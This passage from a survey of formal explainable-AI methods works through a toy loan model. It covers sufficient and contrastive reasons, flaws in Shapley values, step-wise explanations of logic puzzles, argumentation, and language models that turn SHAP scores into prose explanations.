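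there is a possible input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

The loan refusal has two of these as well: {steady job} and {debt, co-signer}. Either change would give her the 5 points she needs.

Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. A set of features "hits" a family of sets if it shares at least one feature with every set in the family. To hit both contrastive explanations, {steady job} and {debt, co-signer}, a set must contain the steady job and either debt or the co-signer. The minimal sets that do this are {steady job, debt} and {steady job, co-signer}, which are the sufficient reasons. Conversely, the minimal sets that hit both sufficient reasons are {steady job} and {debt, co-signer}, the contrastive explanations.

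For any model, a set of fixed features that guarantees the decision must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If it missed one of these explanations entirely, every feature in that explanation would be free to change, and the decision could change with them. Marques-Silva and Huang trace the idea to research from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty machines. Programs now use it to list all the explanations of both kinds, since each explanation they find limits what the others can be.

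The point about the beetle also follows from duality. A feature that belongs to every sufficient reason hits all of them, so it is a contrastive explanation of size one. The steady job is the only such feature in the loan refusal.

### Where scores and reasons disagree

Credit history appears in neither sufficient reason, yet its Shapley value of +0.11 is larger in size than the −0.10 for debt, which does appear. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature irrelevant to a decision if no sufficient reason contains it. To learn how often irrelevant features outscore relevant ones, they examined all 65,534 models that have four yes-or-no inputs and two possible outputs and don't always give the same answer. The loan table is one of these models.

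In 61.7% of the models, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest score. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. Their counts of individual decisions are less alarming. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in 10% of about a million cases and had the largest score in 0.16%. Many of these cases resemble the loan refusal, where the irrelevant feature's score has the opposite sign, so nobody would mistake the feature for a cause of the refusal. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one of the same sign in 1.1% of cases.

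They reject the defence based on signs because an irrelevant feature plays no part in determining the decision or changing it. This is true by their definitions, which are narrow. A steady job would get this applicant the loan only because she also has a long credit history. Without that history, a job would leave her on 3 points. The Shapley value counts the history's contribution, but the sufficient reasons omit it because they cover only what keeps her refused.

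### The cost of finding reasons

The loan model needs no solver, but the difficulty grows quickly for other models. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, collect the known results. "Fast" in this table means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features (and, for a tree, of its size):

| Model | Any sufficient reason | A reason with the fewest features |
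|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Fast | NP-hard |
| Linear model | Fast | Fast |
| Neural network | Hard in general | Harder than NP-hard, as far as anyone knows |

NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a set of fixed feature values guarantees the decision, because a program can visit every branch that agrees with those values and see whether they all end in the same decision. Finding the smallest such set is hard because there are so many sets to compare. For a neural network, even checking one set can require a very large search.

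Linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, avoid both difficulties. The analyst ranks the features by how strongly each one supports the decision, then fixes their values in that order until changing the remaining features can't reverse the decision. For the refusal, the ranking is job (3), debt (2) and co-signer (1). With the job fixed, the applicant could still reach 5 points. With debt fixed as well, the most the applicant could reach is 3, which is too few to reverse the refusal, so the procedure stops at {no steady job, high debt}.

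### Shortening a long reason

Two reasons for the same decision can differ in length even if neither includes anything unnecessary. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) studies machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. In one example, a machine accepts "bbbbb". The third letter alone is enough to explain this, because the machine accepts every five-letter word with a b in that position. Following the machine's steps would instead suggest that the first two letters are the reason, since they bring it to an accepting state. The paper also proves that some families of words need machines whose size doubles with each added unit of difficulty, although the reasons for their decisions never exceed a fixed length. A large model's decisions can therefore have short reasons that a record of its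 computation may not reveal.

One way to avoid long reasons is to look for those with the fewest possible features. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) does this for linear models that can also abstain. Suppose the bank sent totals of 4 and 5 to a clerk, and an applicant with low debt and a long credit history was sent there. A reason for that outcome must guarantee that her total stays between 4 and 5. Only the co-signer is worth little enough to leave open, so the reason needs the other three features. Fernandes and Rocha turn such cases into an optimisation problem for a solver. On ten public datasets, their program ran orders of magnitude faster than two earlier methods. One of the two, Anchors, gave shorter explanations, but it estimates its rules from samples, so they don't always hold.

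Even the shortest exact reason can be too long for a person to follow. Subercaseaux and colleagues construct a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, and the others have a weight of 1 each. If all the features are "yes", every sufficient reason contains 251 of them: the first and any 250 others. But if the first feature is "yes" and the rest are set at random, the total still passes the threshold with a probability of at least 0.999999. An analyst who accepts that small risk of error can give a reason with one feature instead of 251.

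Such a probabilistic reason is a set of features for which

probability that κ(z) = κ(v) ≥ δ

where z agrees with the applicant on the set and has random values elsewhere, and δ is the level of certainty that the analyst demands. In the loan model, "no steady job" alone leads to refusal for 7 of the 8 possible combinations of the other features. It is therefore a reason at any level up to 87.5%.

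Finding the shortest probabilistic reason is hard even for linear models if the probability must be exact. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that it becomes fast if the analyst allows a small margin around δ. Their program ranks the features as before and estimates each probability from random samples. For decision trees, even roughly approximating the shortest length remains hard.

They imagine a bank customer who is given a 95% reason for being refused, which they say means the bank would also reject 95% of applicants with the same profile. This follows from their definition only if applicants' remaining features are random and evenly spread. If most jobless applicants have low debt, a long credit history and a co-signer, the bank could approve most of them even though "no steady job" is an 87.5% reason for refusal.

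### Combining many reasons

A decision can also have too many reasons to list, and an analyst who presents only one has to choose it somehow. Formal feature attribution avoids the choice by counting how often each feature appears. Cuartas Granada and colleagues define it as

FFA(i) = number of sufficient reasons that contain feature i / number of sufficient reasons

Other researchers use the reasons to repair Shapley values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, keep the formula but set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and to 0 if they don't. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) starts from the contrastive explanations, gives each a weight and divides that weight equally among its features. With equal weights for the two contrastive explanations, the scores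 for the loan refusal are:

| Feature | Original Shapley value | Formal feature attribution | Corrected Shapley value | Score from contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | −0.39 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Debt | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Co-signer | −0.06 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Credit history | +0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three newer methods all give credit history 0, and they treat debt and the co-signer alike, although low debt adds twice as many points. Treating them alike is reasonable for this applicant, who would need both if she had no job. Formal feature attribution, which Cuartas Granada and colleagues call unbiased, avoids favouring whichever reason a program finds first. But counting every reason equally is also a choice, and other choices give different numbers in the table.

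Létoffé and colleagues compared how the original and corrected Shapley values rank features on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and was below 0.25 on about half the datasets. They report "essentially no correlation", which overstates the result, given the figure for iris. Still, an analyst who switched scores would name different features on many datasets. The comparison can't establish which features are the right ones to name, because it assumes membership in a sufficient reason as the standard.

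### Axioms for contrastive explanations

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because requirements that each sound reasonable can conflict. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, state nine axioms for explanations of how a decision could have been different, and work out which combinations any method could satisfy. Four of the axioms are:

- *Success*: every case gets an explanation.
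- *Non-triviality*: no explanation is empty.
- *Feasibility*: an explanation mentions only facts that are true of the case.
- *Equivalence*: cases with the same decision get the same explanations.

No method can satisfy all four, as two more loan applicants show. Ana has a steady job and a co-signer, but high debt and a short credit history. Ben has low debt and a long credit history, but no job and no co-signer. Each has 4 points, and the bank refuses both. Equivalence requires that they get the same explanation, but they have no fact in common to include in it.

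Ana's case also shows that a bank can't always keep three promises about its advice. Suppose it promises that every refused applicant will get advice, that the advice will mention only things to change, and that those changes will guarantee approval whatever happens to the applicant's other features. Ana could reduce her debt and build up a longer credit history, but if she then lost her job and her co-signer, she would be in Ben's position. The bank has to give up one of the promises, and in practice it would probably give up the third by assuming that the rest of her situation stays the same.

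For the original applicant, "get a steady job" depends on the same assumption, since it works only while she keeps her long credit history. "Get a steady job and reduce your debt" would get her the loan in any case. Amgoud and Cooper show that their axioms distinguish five types of explanation, three of them new, and that nearly all existing methods produce the same type.

### Reasons made of visual concepts

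For an image classifier, a sufficient reason made of pixels would be correct but hard to understand. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for reasons made of concepts such as "harbour" and "forest". OCCAM, the procedure in the previous section, erased one concept at a time from the picture itself. Canizales and colleagues erase sets of concepts from the network's internal description of the picture:

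1. They use CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to represent each concept as a direction in a space of numbers.
2. They fit a translation between CLIP's numbers and the classifier's.
3. To erase a concept, they change the description of the picture until it has no similarity to the concept's direction, while trying to leave the other concepts as they were.
4. They search for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when they erase all the others, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes it.

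With 20 concepts, a complete check of one set can involve up to a million combinations. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to a single run of the classifier's last stage by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Their experiments support this assumption, but the guarantee holds only if it is true. A classifier could violate it by recognising a ship when only "harbour" remains, then changing its answer when "countryside" is restored.

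In tests on three classifiers and two collections of images, a few short reasons accounted for the predictions on a large majority of the pictures. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships, and "forest" alone for some pictures of deer. Both concepts describe the surroundings, but captions about harbours often mention ships, so the direction for "harbour" may carry some information about ships as well. The concept's name could then mislead an analyst into thinking that the classifier recognises harbours rather than ships. Concept names can mislead in the same way in a leaky bottleneck model.

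### Guarantees that cover impossible cases

A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. The applicant's debt is part of one reason only because a jobless person with low debt, a long credit history and a co-signer would get the loan. If the law allowed only people with steady jobs to have co-signers, no such person could exist. "No steady job" would then be enough to guarantee refusal, but the reason the bank gives her would still include her debt.

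Many versions of Shapley values also depend on the model's outputs for impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a third feature that is always the product of the first two. To calculate a score, the usual method keeps the first two and substitutes other values for the third, which produces inputs where the third is no longer their product. The training data contained nothing similar, so the model's outputs for these inputs may be arbitrary, but they still affect the score. Kumar and colleagues also cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but treated the artificial cases fairly, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

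An analyst who knows the rule about co-signers can restrict the guarantee to cases that can occur by giving the rule to the solver as an extra condition. The applicant's only sufficient reason is then {no steady job}, and her only contrastive explanation is {steady job}.

Analysts seldom know all such rules. Létoffé and colleagues offer a version that doesn't require them, in which the guarantee has to hold only for a sample of cases, such as the model's training data. Each check is also fast, because a program can go through the sample instead of searching all possible inputs. In their experiments, they used the cases that SHAP had generated, which made the comparison with SHAP fair but did not keep out unrealistic cases.

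A guarantee over a sample is also much weaker. Suppose jobless people are allowed to have co-signers, but the bank's records include no jobless person with low debt, a long credit history and a co-signer. The check would accept "no steady job" as a guarantee of refusal, even though such an applicant would get the loan.

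## Joining features and background knowledge into a chain of steps

A sufficient reason is an unordered set of facts that together guarantee a decision. The applicant's high debt and lack of a steady job guarantee the refusal, but to see why, she still has to work through the points table herself. A line of reasoning would set out those steps in order.

Much of the research on producing such steps automatically began with logic puzzles, where every rule is explicit and anyone can check the reasoning.

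### Explaining a puzzle step by step

Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, worked on puzzles where the player uses written clues to match people, dishes and prices. A stuck player sent them one about four people who each ordered a different pasta, with a different sauce, at a different price. All these puzzles also have two unwritten rules: each item goes with exactly one item of every other kind, and matches carry over. For example, if Angie chose arrabbiata and the arrabbiata came with farfalle, then Angie ate farfalle.

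A solver finds the answer quickly, but it may combine many clues and rules at once. Bogaerts and colleagues wanted a sequence that a person could follow. They define a step by three sets: E, the facts it uses; S, the constraints it uses (clues or rules); and N, the new facts it derives. The step is valid if

E and S together imply N

A step is non-redundant if removing any fact from E or any constraint from S would leave too little to derive the new fact. To find such a step, the program assumes that the new fact is false, which contradicts the known facts and constraints. It then discards facts and constraints until removing any more would eliminate the contradiction, and those that remain make up the step.

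Usually many steps are possible, so the program needs a measure of difficulty. For the puzzles, Bogaerts and colleagues used

cost = base cost + number of facts in E + 5 × number of constraints in S

The base cost is 0 for a single unwritten rule, 100 for several unwritten rules without a clue, and otherwise 100 for each clue. A step that applies one unwritten rule to three known facts costs 8, and a step that uses one clue and nothing else costs 105. The researchers based these numbers on their own observations of which steps were easy.

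The program takes the easiest step, adds the new facts to the known ones, and repeats this until there is nothing left to derive. Always taking the easiest next step may not give the easiest sequence overall, but there are too many sequences to compare. Nine puzzles from a book took between 110 and 122 steps each, and the pasta puzzle took 83. In each of the nine, more than 80% of the steps used a single unwritten rule. No step in any puzzle needed two clues at once.

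Some steps were still hard to follow. In the pasta puzzle, one clue states that the person who ordered rotini paid either $8 more or $8 less than Damon. Together with three known facts and the unwritten rules, it implies that farfalle does not cost $8, which few people would see at a glance. The program breaks such a step down by assuming the opposite:

1. Suppose farfalle costs $8. Damon did not eat farfalle, so he did not pay $8.
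2. Farfalle then does not cost $16. Neither does capellini or tagliolini, so rotini must.
3. By the clue, Damon then paid $8, since the puzzle has no $24 dish. This contradicts the first line, so farfalle does not cost $8.

The program found such a breakdown for every step that combined a clue with other rules. The breakdowns averaged two to four lines, depending on the puzzle. Bogaerts and colleagues used cost as a stand-in for difficulty throughout. Their program took between 15 minutes and a few hours to explain one puzzle.

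### Learning which steps people prefer

Discarding unnecessary items leaves a step with no redundant parts, but a different step may be simpler. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds the simplest step and proves that it is the simplest. It relies on the same duality that connects sufficient reasons with contrastive explanations. The new algorithms were up to 56% faster on average than the earlier approach.

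The lowest-cost step is the easiest to follow only if the cost function accurately measures difficulty. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne et al., 2025) gives two explanations of why one Sudoku cell must contain a 6. One uses four known digits and three rules, and the other uses eight known digits and one rule. The second is larger but easier, because the player only has to notice which digit is missing.

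Foschini and colleagues let the player's choices set the costs. Their program describes each step by a list of counts, such as the number of row rules or of nearby digits it uses, and gives each count a weight. It shows the player two steps, asks which is better, and updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + η × (counts for the rejected step − counts for the chosen step)

Here η controls the size of the change. If the player chooses a step with one rule over a step with three, the program penalizes rules more heavily and uses fewer of them.

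The program learns little from pairs in which one step is better in every respect. Foschini and colleagues' method, MACHOP, therefore requires the second step in each pair to be better than the first in at least one count. It also favours pairs that differ in counts that seem important to the player or that it has rarely compared.

Thirty people tried MACHOP on Sudoku. After 10 choices, they preferred the smallest possible steps to MACHOP's learned steps, by 52% to 25%. After 30 choices, they preferred MACHOP's steps in 71% of comparisons and the smallest steps in 11%, and had no preference in the rest. An earlier learning method won only 45% of its comparisons at that point.

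This is good evidence that size is a poor measure of ease, at least in Sudoku. But the participants only said which step they preferred, and each judged about 400 pairs over 45 to 90 minutes. A refused loan applicant wouldn't sit through even 30 comparisons, so a bank would have to learn the weights from other people, and those weights might not suit her.

### Turning a solver's proof into steps

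Many solvers can write a proof of their answer that another program can check. In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) convert that proof into the steps of an explanation instead of searching for every step from scratch. They studied problems with no solution, such as a factory schedule with an impossible deadline, where the user wants to know what makes it impossible.

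A solver's proof is hard to read because its lines can be long "either … or" statements, and some of them concern variables that the software introduced for its own use. The conversion works as follows:

1. Delete every line about an introduced variable, and pass its reasons on to the later lines that relied on it.
2. Replace the solver's internal constraints with the ones the user wrote.
3. Delete every line that no later line uses.
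4. Delete every line about more than one variable, again passing on its reasons. The remaining lines state simple facts, such as "x is at most 5".
5. As an option, search for a smaller set of reasons for each line.

Without the fifth stage, the method was about 100 times faster than the best earlier method on Sudokus and schedules, but its steps were harder. In unsolvable Sudokus, the most complicated step in a sequence used 7.5 rules on average, compared with 1.2 for the earlier method. Searching all the available constraints for smaller sets of reasons reduced this to 3.4 and was still at least 10 times faster than the earlier method. On schedules, this version almost matched the earlier method, with an average of 2.2 steps compared with 2.1.

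After the fifth stage, a line may no longer reflect how the solver reached its conclusion. Bleukx and colleagues require only that each line follow from the reasons given for it.

### A chain for the loan refusal

The loan table can be written as two constraints, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

total = 3 × steady job + 2 × low debt + 2 × long credit history + 1 × co-signer

the bank approves the loan exactly when total ≥ 5

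From these and the sufficient reason {no steady job, high debt}, an analyst can build a short chain:

1. The applicant has no steady job. That puts 3 of the 8 points out of reach, so her total is at most 5.
2. She also has high debt. That puts 2 more points out of reach, so her total is at most 3.
3. Approval takes 5 points, so the bank refuses her.

Every line is true of the model, but line 2 does not meet Bogaerts and colleagues' definition of a step, because it does not follow from line 1 and her debt alone. Someone with high debt and at most 5 points could have a job and a long credit history, and so have exactly 5 points. Line 2 has to use her lack of a job again, which makes line 1 unnecessary. Bleukx and colleagues' third stage would delete line 1, although many readers would probably find the chain harder to follow without it. The analyst could make line 1 necessary by adding a variable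 for the points still possible after each fact. Bleukx and colleagues remove such extra variables when the software introduces them, but suggest that some might help shorten an explanation.

An argument by contradiction avoids the problem. Suppose the bank had approved her. Then she had at least 5 points. Without a steady job, she would need all three other features, which are worth exactly 5 together. One of these is low debt, but her debt is high, so the bank can't have approved her.

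### Reasoning with a decision tree and background knowledge

The loan model is already a short formula. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that does similar reasoning for decision trees. The tool turns each path through the tree into a list of linear constraints, which compare a weighted sum of features with a number. The user can add background knowledge in the same form, such as "age can't go down". A solver then looks for cases that satisfy all the constraints.

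State and colleagues introduce the idea with a cup of water. The room is at temperature T₁, a heater adds T₂, and a small tree classifies the water as liquid or not liquid. If T₁ is −10°C and T₂ is 20°C, most tools can explain the answer for that one case with the rule

0 < T₁ + T₂ < 100 → liquid

With REASONX, the user can fix T₁ at −10 and leave T₂ open. The water is then liquid if the heater adds more than 10 but less than 110 degrees, and not liquid otherwise. This answer covers a range of cases, and the user can build on it in the next query.

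Contrastive explanations work in the same way. Suppose a tree has a single question, whether x₁ + x₂ is less than 5, and a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2 gets a refusal. The user wants to know what would lead to approval if x₁ can't change:

1. The approved case must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5.
2. Background knowledge fixes x₁ at 2.
3. So x₂ must be at least 3, and the smallest sufficient change is from 2 to 3.

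If the owner retrains the model and the limit rises to 6, the user can require approval by both versions, which gives x₂ ≥ 4. State and colleagues found a real example by training two trees on separate halves of an income dataset. For one person, the first tree's prediction changed once capital gains passed 5,095.5, and the second tree's changed once they passed 5,119, so advice to reach 5,100 would have stopped working after a switch to the second tree.

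The same kind of query works for the loan table. If the analyst fixes only "no steady job" and asks which applicants get approval, the answer is those with all three of the other features. The imagined law that only people with steady jobs can have co-signers becomes one more constraint:

co-signer ≤ steady job

The query then has no answer.

For models other than trees, REASONX reasons about a surrogate tree. State and colleagues tested surrogates that asked at most three questions in a row, on five datasets about income and credit. These surrogates gave the same output as the original model in between 77% and 98% of cases. On the income data, State and colleagues also compared REASONX's contrastive examples with those of a tool called DiCE, and its rules with those of Anchors. The REASONX figures below are for a surrogate with 92% fidelity, over 100 test cases:

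| Measure | Earlier tool | REASONX |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest contrastive example | 0.82 (DiCE, five examples per case) | 0.07 |
| Cases with a contrastive example | 100% (DiCE) | 96% |
| Precision of the rule | 93% (Anchors) | 98% |
| Share of cases the rule covers | 17% (Anchors) | 69% |
| Conditions in the rule | 2.7 (Anchors) | 3.0 |
| Cases with a rule | 100% (Anchors) | 70% |

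The last row makes the comparison with Anchors less impressive. Both tools' rules needed a confidence of at least 95%, and REASONX gave no rule when the surrogate fell below that. Its averages therefore leave out 30% of the cases, which were probably the harder ones.

The short distances also need care, because the nearest point where the surrogate's output changes may not be where the original model's does. REASONX can check this by drawing 10,000 cases from the region an answer describes and running the original model on them. State and colleagues designed the tool for developers and leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether other people could use it to express what they know.

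### Arguments for and against a decision

The chains so far contain only reasons that lead to the decision. But the applicant's long credit history counts in her favour, and she may want to know why it wasn't enough. Computational argumentation represents conflicting reasons as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. For instance:

- A: She has a long credit history, so the bank should lend to her.
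- B: She has no steady job, so she may be unable to repay. This attacks A.
- C: She has a pension that is as regular as a wage. This attacks B.

A semantics is a rule that determines which arguments are accepted. Most semantics start from admissible sets. A set is admissible if no member attacks another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument back. Suppose argument B attacks argument A. B is accepted and A is rejected unless a third argument, C, attacks B. C then defends A, and A and C are accepted together.

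The debate now supports lending to her, but it is a false account of the loan model, which has no pension feature and would still refuse her.

Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, build the arguments automatically. One of their examples uses the records of 891 passengers on the Titanic:

1. They divide numerical features into ranges that help to separate survivors from the dead, such as "under 6.5 years old".
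2. A causal discovery algorithm tests which features remain statistically related when it takes others into account, and proposes which ones influence which. They run it twice on slightly different encodings of the data and drop any link on which the runs conflict.
3. Each range or category becomes an argument, and so do "survived" and "died". A link with a positive correlation counts as support and a link with a negative correlation as an attack. Ranges of the same feature attack each other.
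4. They convert support into attacks. For example, if one argument supports a second and the second attacks a third, the first attacks the third as well. Stronger correlations make an attack more likely to be included, and the program examines the 50 most probable versions of the whole network.
5. In each version, it looks for semi-stable sets, which are admissible sets that accept or attack as many arguments as possible.

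Salgado and colleagues report two such sets for the Titanic. One joins "male", "third class" and a very low fare with "died", and the other joins "female", "first class" and a moderate fare with "survived". They interpret these as competing cases, each consistent and defensible against objections based on the other.

Both sets also contain "under 6.5 years old", so a reader can't tell whether being a young child helped a passenger survive. A woman in third class fits neither set. The more serious problem is that the arguments come from the passengers' records and actual fates, without any input from a trained model. A classifier that ignored sex and relied on fares would therefore get the same explanation.

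To validate the method, Salgado and colleagues compared its results with a decision tree and SHAP scores, which also ranked sex, class and age highly. This agreement is some evidence that the method finds real patterns in the data, but it can't show how a particular classifier used them. The researchers call their explanations plausible hypotheses and plan to measure fidelity later.

A system that makes its decision through arguments avoids this problem. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people the evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation. In its medical example, symptoms and test results support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, which a formula adjusts based on the arguments that support or attack it. Antivirals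 and antibiotics both end at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add evidence and see the new ranking.

Because this network produces the ranking, an explanation drawn from it describes the actual calculation. The explanation could still be medically wrong if someone chose the wrong links or weights.

These papers offer little evidence that argumentation helps users. Yin and colleagues set out a research agenda. Salgado and colleagues did not test readers, but they point out that lawyers and doctors already reason by weighing arguments. That is a good reason to try the format, but a network with dozens of attacks between arguments may be much harder to follow than a lawyer's case.

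### Rules with exceptions

Answer set programming is a language for writing if-then rules that can have exceptions. It could serve as the kind of reasoning engine that Doran and colleagues sketched, with the domain knowledge stored as rules. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, survey the tools for explaining its conclusions, using a program about donkeys:

- An old donkey is sold unless it is a musician.
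- A donkey is a musician unless it is sold.
- A donkey over 10 is old.
- One particular donkey is 25.

In one solution, the donkey is sold. To explain this, a tool called xASP2 draws a tree in which "sold" depends on "old" and on an assumption that the donkey is not a musician, while "old" depends on the donkey's age. Another tool, xclingo, leaves out the assumption but lets the programmer attach a plain-language sentence to each rule for use in explanations.

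The assumption matters because the program has a second solution, in which the donkey is a musician and stays. The tree correctly explains the sale in the first solution but gives no reason to prefer that solution to the second.

"Not" also has a special meaning in these programs: "not P" is true whenever the program can't derive P. Suppose a bank's knowledge base has the rule that an applicant has no assured income if she does not have a job and does not have a pension. If an applicant has no job and nobody recorded her pension, the program would conclude that she has no assured income. Each step would follow from the rules, but the explanation would state that she has no pension when the pension is only missing from the records.

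### Steps about the model and steps about the world

Two sentences about the refusal look alike:

- She has no steady job, so her total is at most 5.
- She has no steady job, so she is more likely to default.

The first step is about the model, and anyone with the points table can check it. Checking the second takes records of how borrowers behaved, because it is a claim about the world and its truth doesn't depend on the table. If people without steady jobs began repaying as reliably as everyone else, the second step would become false, but the model would still give them 3 fewer points until the bank changed it.

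A statement about the world can still belong in an explanation, depending on what the explanation is for. "People without steady jobs default more often" could help justify the bank's rule, since a lender should be able to show that its criteria predict repayment. But the statement may have played no part in the model, because the 3 points might reflect something that tends to accompany a steady job, such as age.

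The bank might instead mean that the algorithm gave employment 3 points because jobless borrowers default more often. This is a claim about training, and it needs its own evidence. The bank could check whether the pattern appears in its past loans, then retrain the model on data without the pattern and see whether the points fall.

Background knowledge can also limit the cases a statement about the model has to cover, as the rule about co-signers did. The conclusion "Nobody without a steady job can get the loan" is about the model but depends on a fact about the world. If the law made an exception for one jobless applicant with a co-signer, the conclusion could become false without any change to the model.

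The two kinds of step are easy to confuse when a statement about the world is familiar. Salgado and colleagues write that being female supports survival because of the policy of evacuating women and children first. That policy helps explain why more women survived. It might also explain why a classifier trained on the records would learn to use sex, but only a test of the classifier could show that it did.

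A bank can avoid the confusion by giving its applicant two separate statements. It could first tell her that with high debt and no steady job, she could get at most 3 of the 5 points she needed. It could then explain that it gives points for a steady job because, in its records, borrowers who had one repaid more often. She could accept the first statement and dispute the second, for instance by pointing to her pension.

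### Chains built on a surrogate

Steps about a surrogate are harder to classify because they are exactly true of the surrogate but only approximately true of the model that made the decision. Some philosophers and computer scientists object that such explanations are rationalisations, like the reasons a person makes up after acting on impulse. Their grounds are that the surrogate computes its output differently from the original model and sometimes gives a different output.

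One reply compares surrogates with idealised models in science. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. This is false of every real gas, but the law still helps people understand why the pressure in a sealed container rises with temperature. If false simplifications can produce understanding in physics, a surrogate can help someone understand a model without having perfect fidelity or using the same method of calculation.

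The reply is convincing about the method of calculation. The loan model adds up points and never works out a ceiling, but the chain about ceilings of 5 and 3 is a good explanation because every line follows from the table. Similarly, Bleukx and colleagues' shortened proofs can differ from the solver's steps without stating anything false about the problem.

A bigger difficulty is that a surrogate's outputs can differ from the model's. Suppose a very simple surrogate for the loan model approves everyone with a steady job and refuses everyone else. It agrees with the points table for 13 of the 16 possible applicants, or 81%. For the original applicant, it correctly gives the chain "no steady job, therefore refused" and correctly implies that a job would get her the loan.

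Now take an applicant with low debt and a long credit history, but no job and no co-signer. The table gives him 4 points, one short of approval, so the bank refuses him. The surrogate correctly predicts the refusal and shows that a job would change the decision. But a co-signer would also be enough, and because the surrogate leaves out co-signers, its explanation omits what may be his easiest way to get the loan.

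A surrogate can therefore be a useful idealisation or a misleading one, depending on the case and on what the reader wants to know. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law fails, such as at very high pressure, and can avoid using it there. A fidelity of 81% or 92% doesn't show an analyst where a surrogate fails, because it is an average over many cases. Before giving a surrogate's reasoning to an applicant, the analyst should run the original model on her case, on the changes the explanation recommends, and on some changes it leaves out.

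## Having a language model write the explanation

Once the bank has chosen the terms, features and steps of its explanation, it has to put them into a letter. A program could fill in a template such as "Your [feature] reduced your chance of approval", but every reader would get the same stiff sentence. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the explanations instead.

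This approach usually involves three programs. A predictor, such as a random forest, makes the decision. An attribution method, nearly always SHAP, gives each feature a signed score. A language model then turns the table of scores into a prose explanation, called a narrative. The language model plays no part in the decision and normally has no access to the predictor, so whatever it writes about the predictor must come from the table or from patterns it learned in training.

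### Stories from SHAP scores

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced a version called XAIstories. They trained random forests on data about football awards, school results and German loans. For each case, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of how SHAP works, the prediction, and a table of feature values and scores. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the random forest could have made this prediction.

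Other stories explained the mistakes of an image classifier. A program blurred one part of a picture at a time to find which part changed the classifier's answer. In one picture, the classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, but not when a cloud was blurred. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud resembled the trail of a missile launch. The blurring showed that the cloud mattered, but nobody tested whether its resemblance to a trail was the reason.

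In surveys, members of the public found the SHAP stories convincing in 93% of cases and data scientists in 78%. Five of the 36 data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might be wrong, one of them calling this "postulating beyond the facts". A further survey tested comprehension. Sixty-eight people answered four questions about loan decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot:

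| Task | Correct with a story | Correct with a plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 84% | 34% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 65% | 49% |
| Choose the statement that matches the story or plot | 68% | 62% |
| Make the same loan decision as the model | 44% | 44% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. They are good evidence that most people get more out of a paragraph than out of a SHAP plot, but the surveys did not measure the stories' accuracy. The loan story that Martens and colleagues print as an example wrongly describes the applicant as a homeowner, when the table lists him as renting.

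### Matching a style and grading the result

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido et al., 2024) divides the work between a Narrator and a Grader, both running on GPT-4o. The Narrator writes in the style of a few sample narratives, since a house buyer and a security analyst may want different kinds of prose. The Grader scores each narrative for accuracy (agreement with the SHAP scores), fluency (resemblance to the samples), completeness and conciseness.

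The Grader agreed with people on 96% of narratives in two test sets of 50, one for accuracy and one for completeness. That figure probably flatters it, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions on the same narratives. They then used it to grade 2,197 narratives about house prices, students, mushrooms and malware. These are average scores out of 4:

| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
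|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| One handwritten | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| One handwritten, three generated | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

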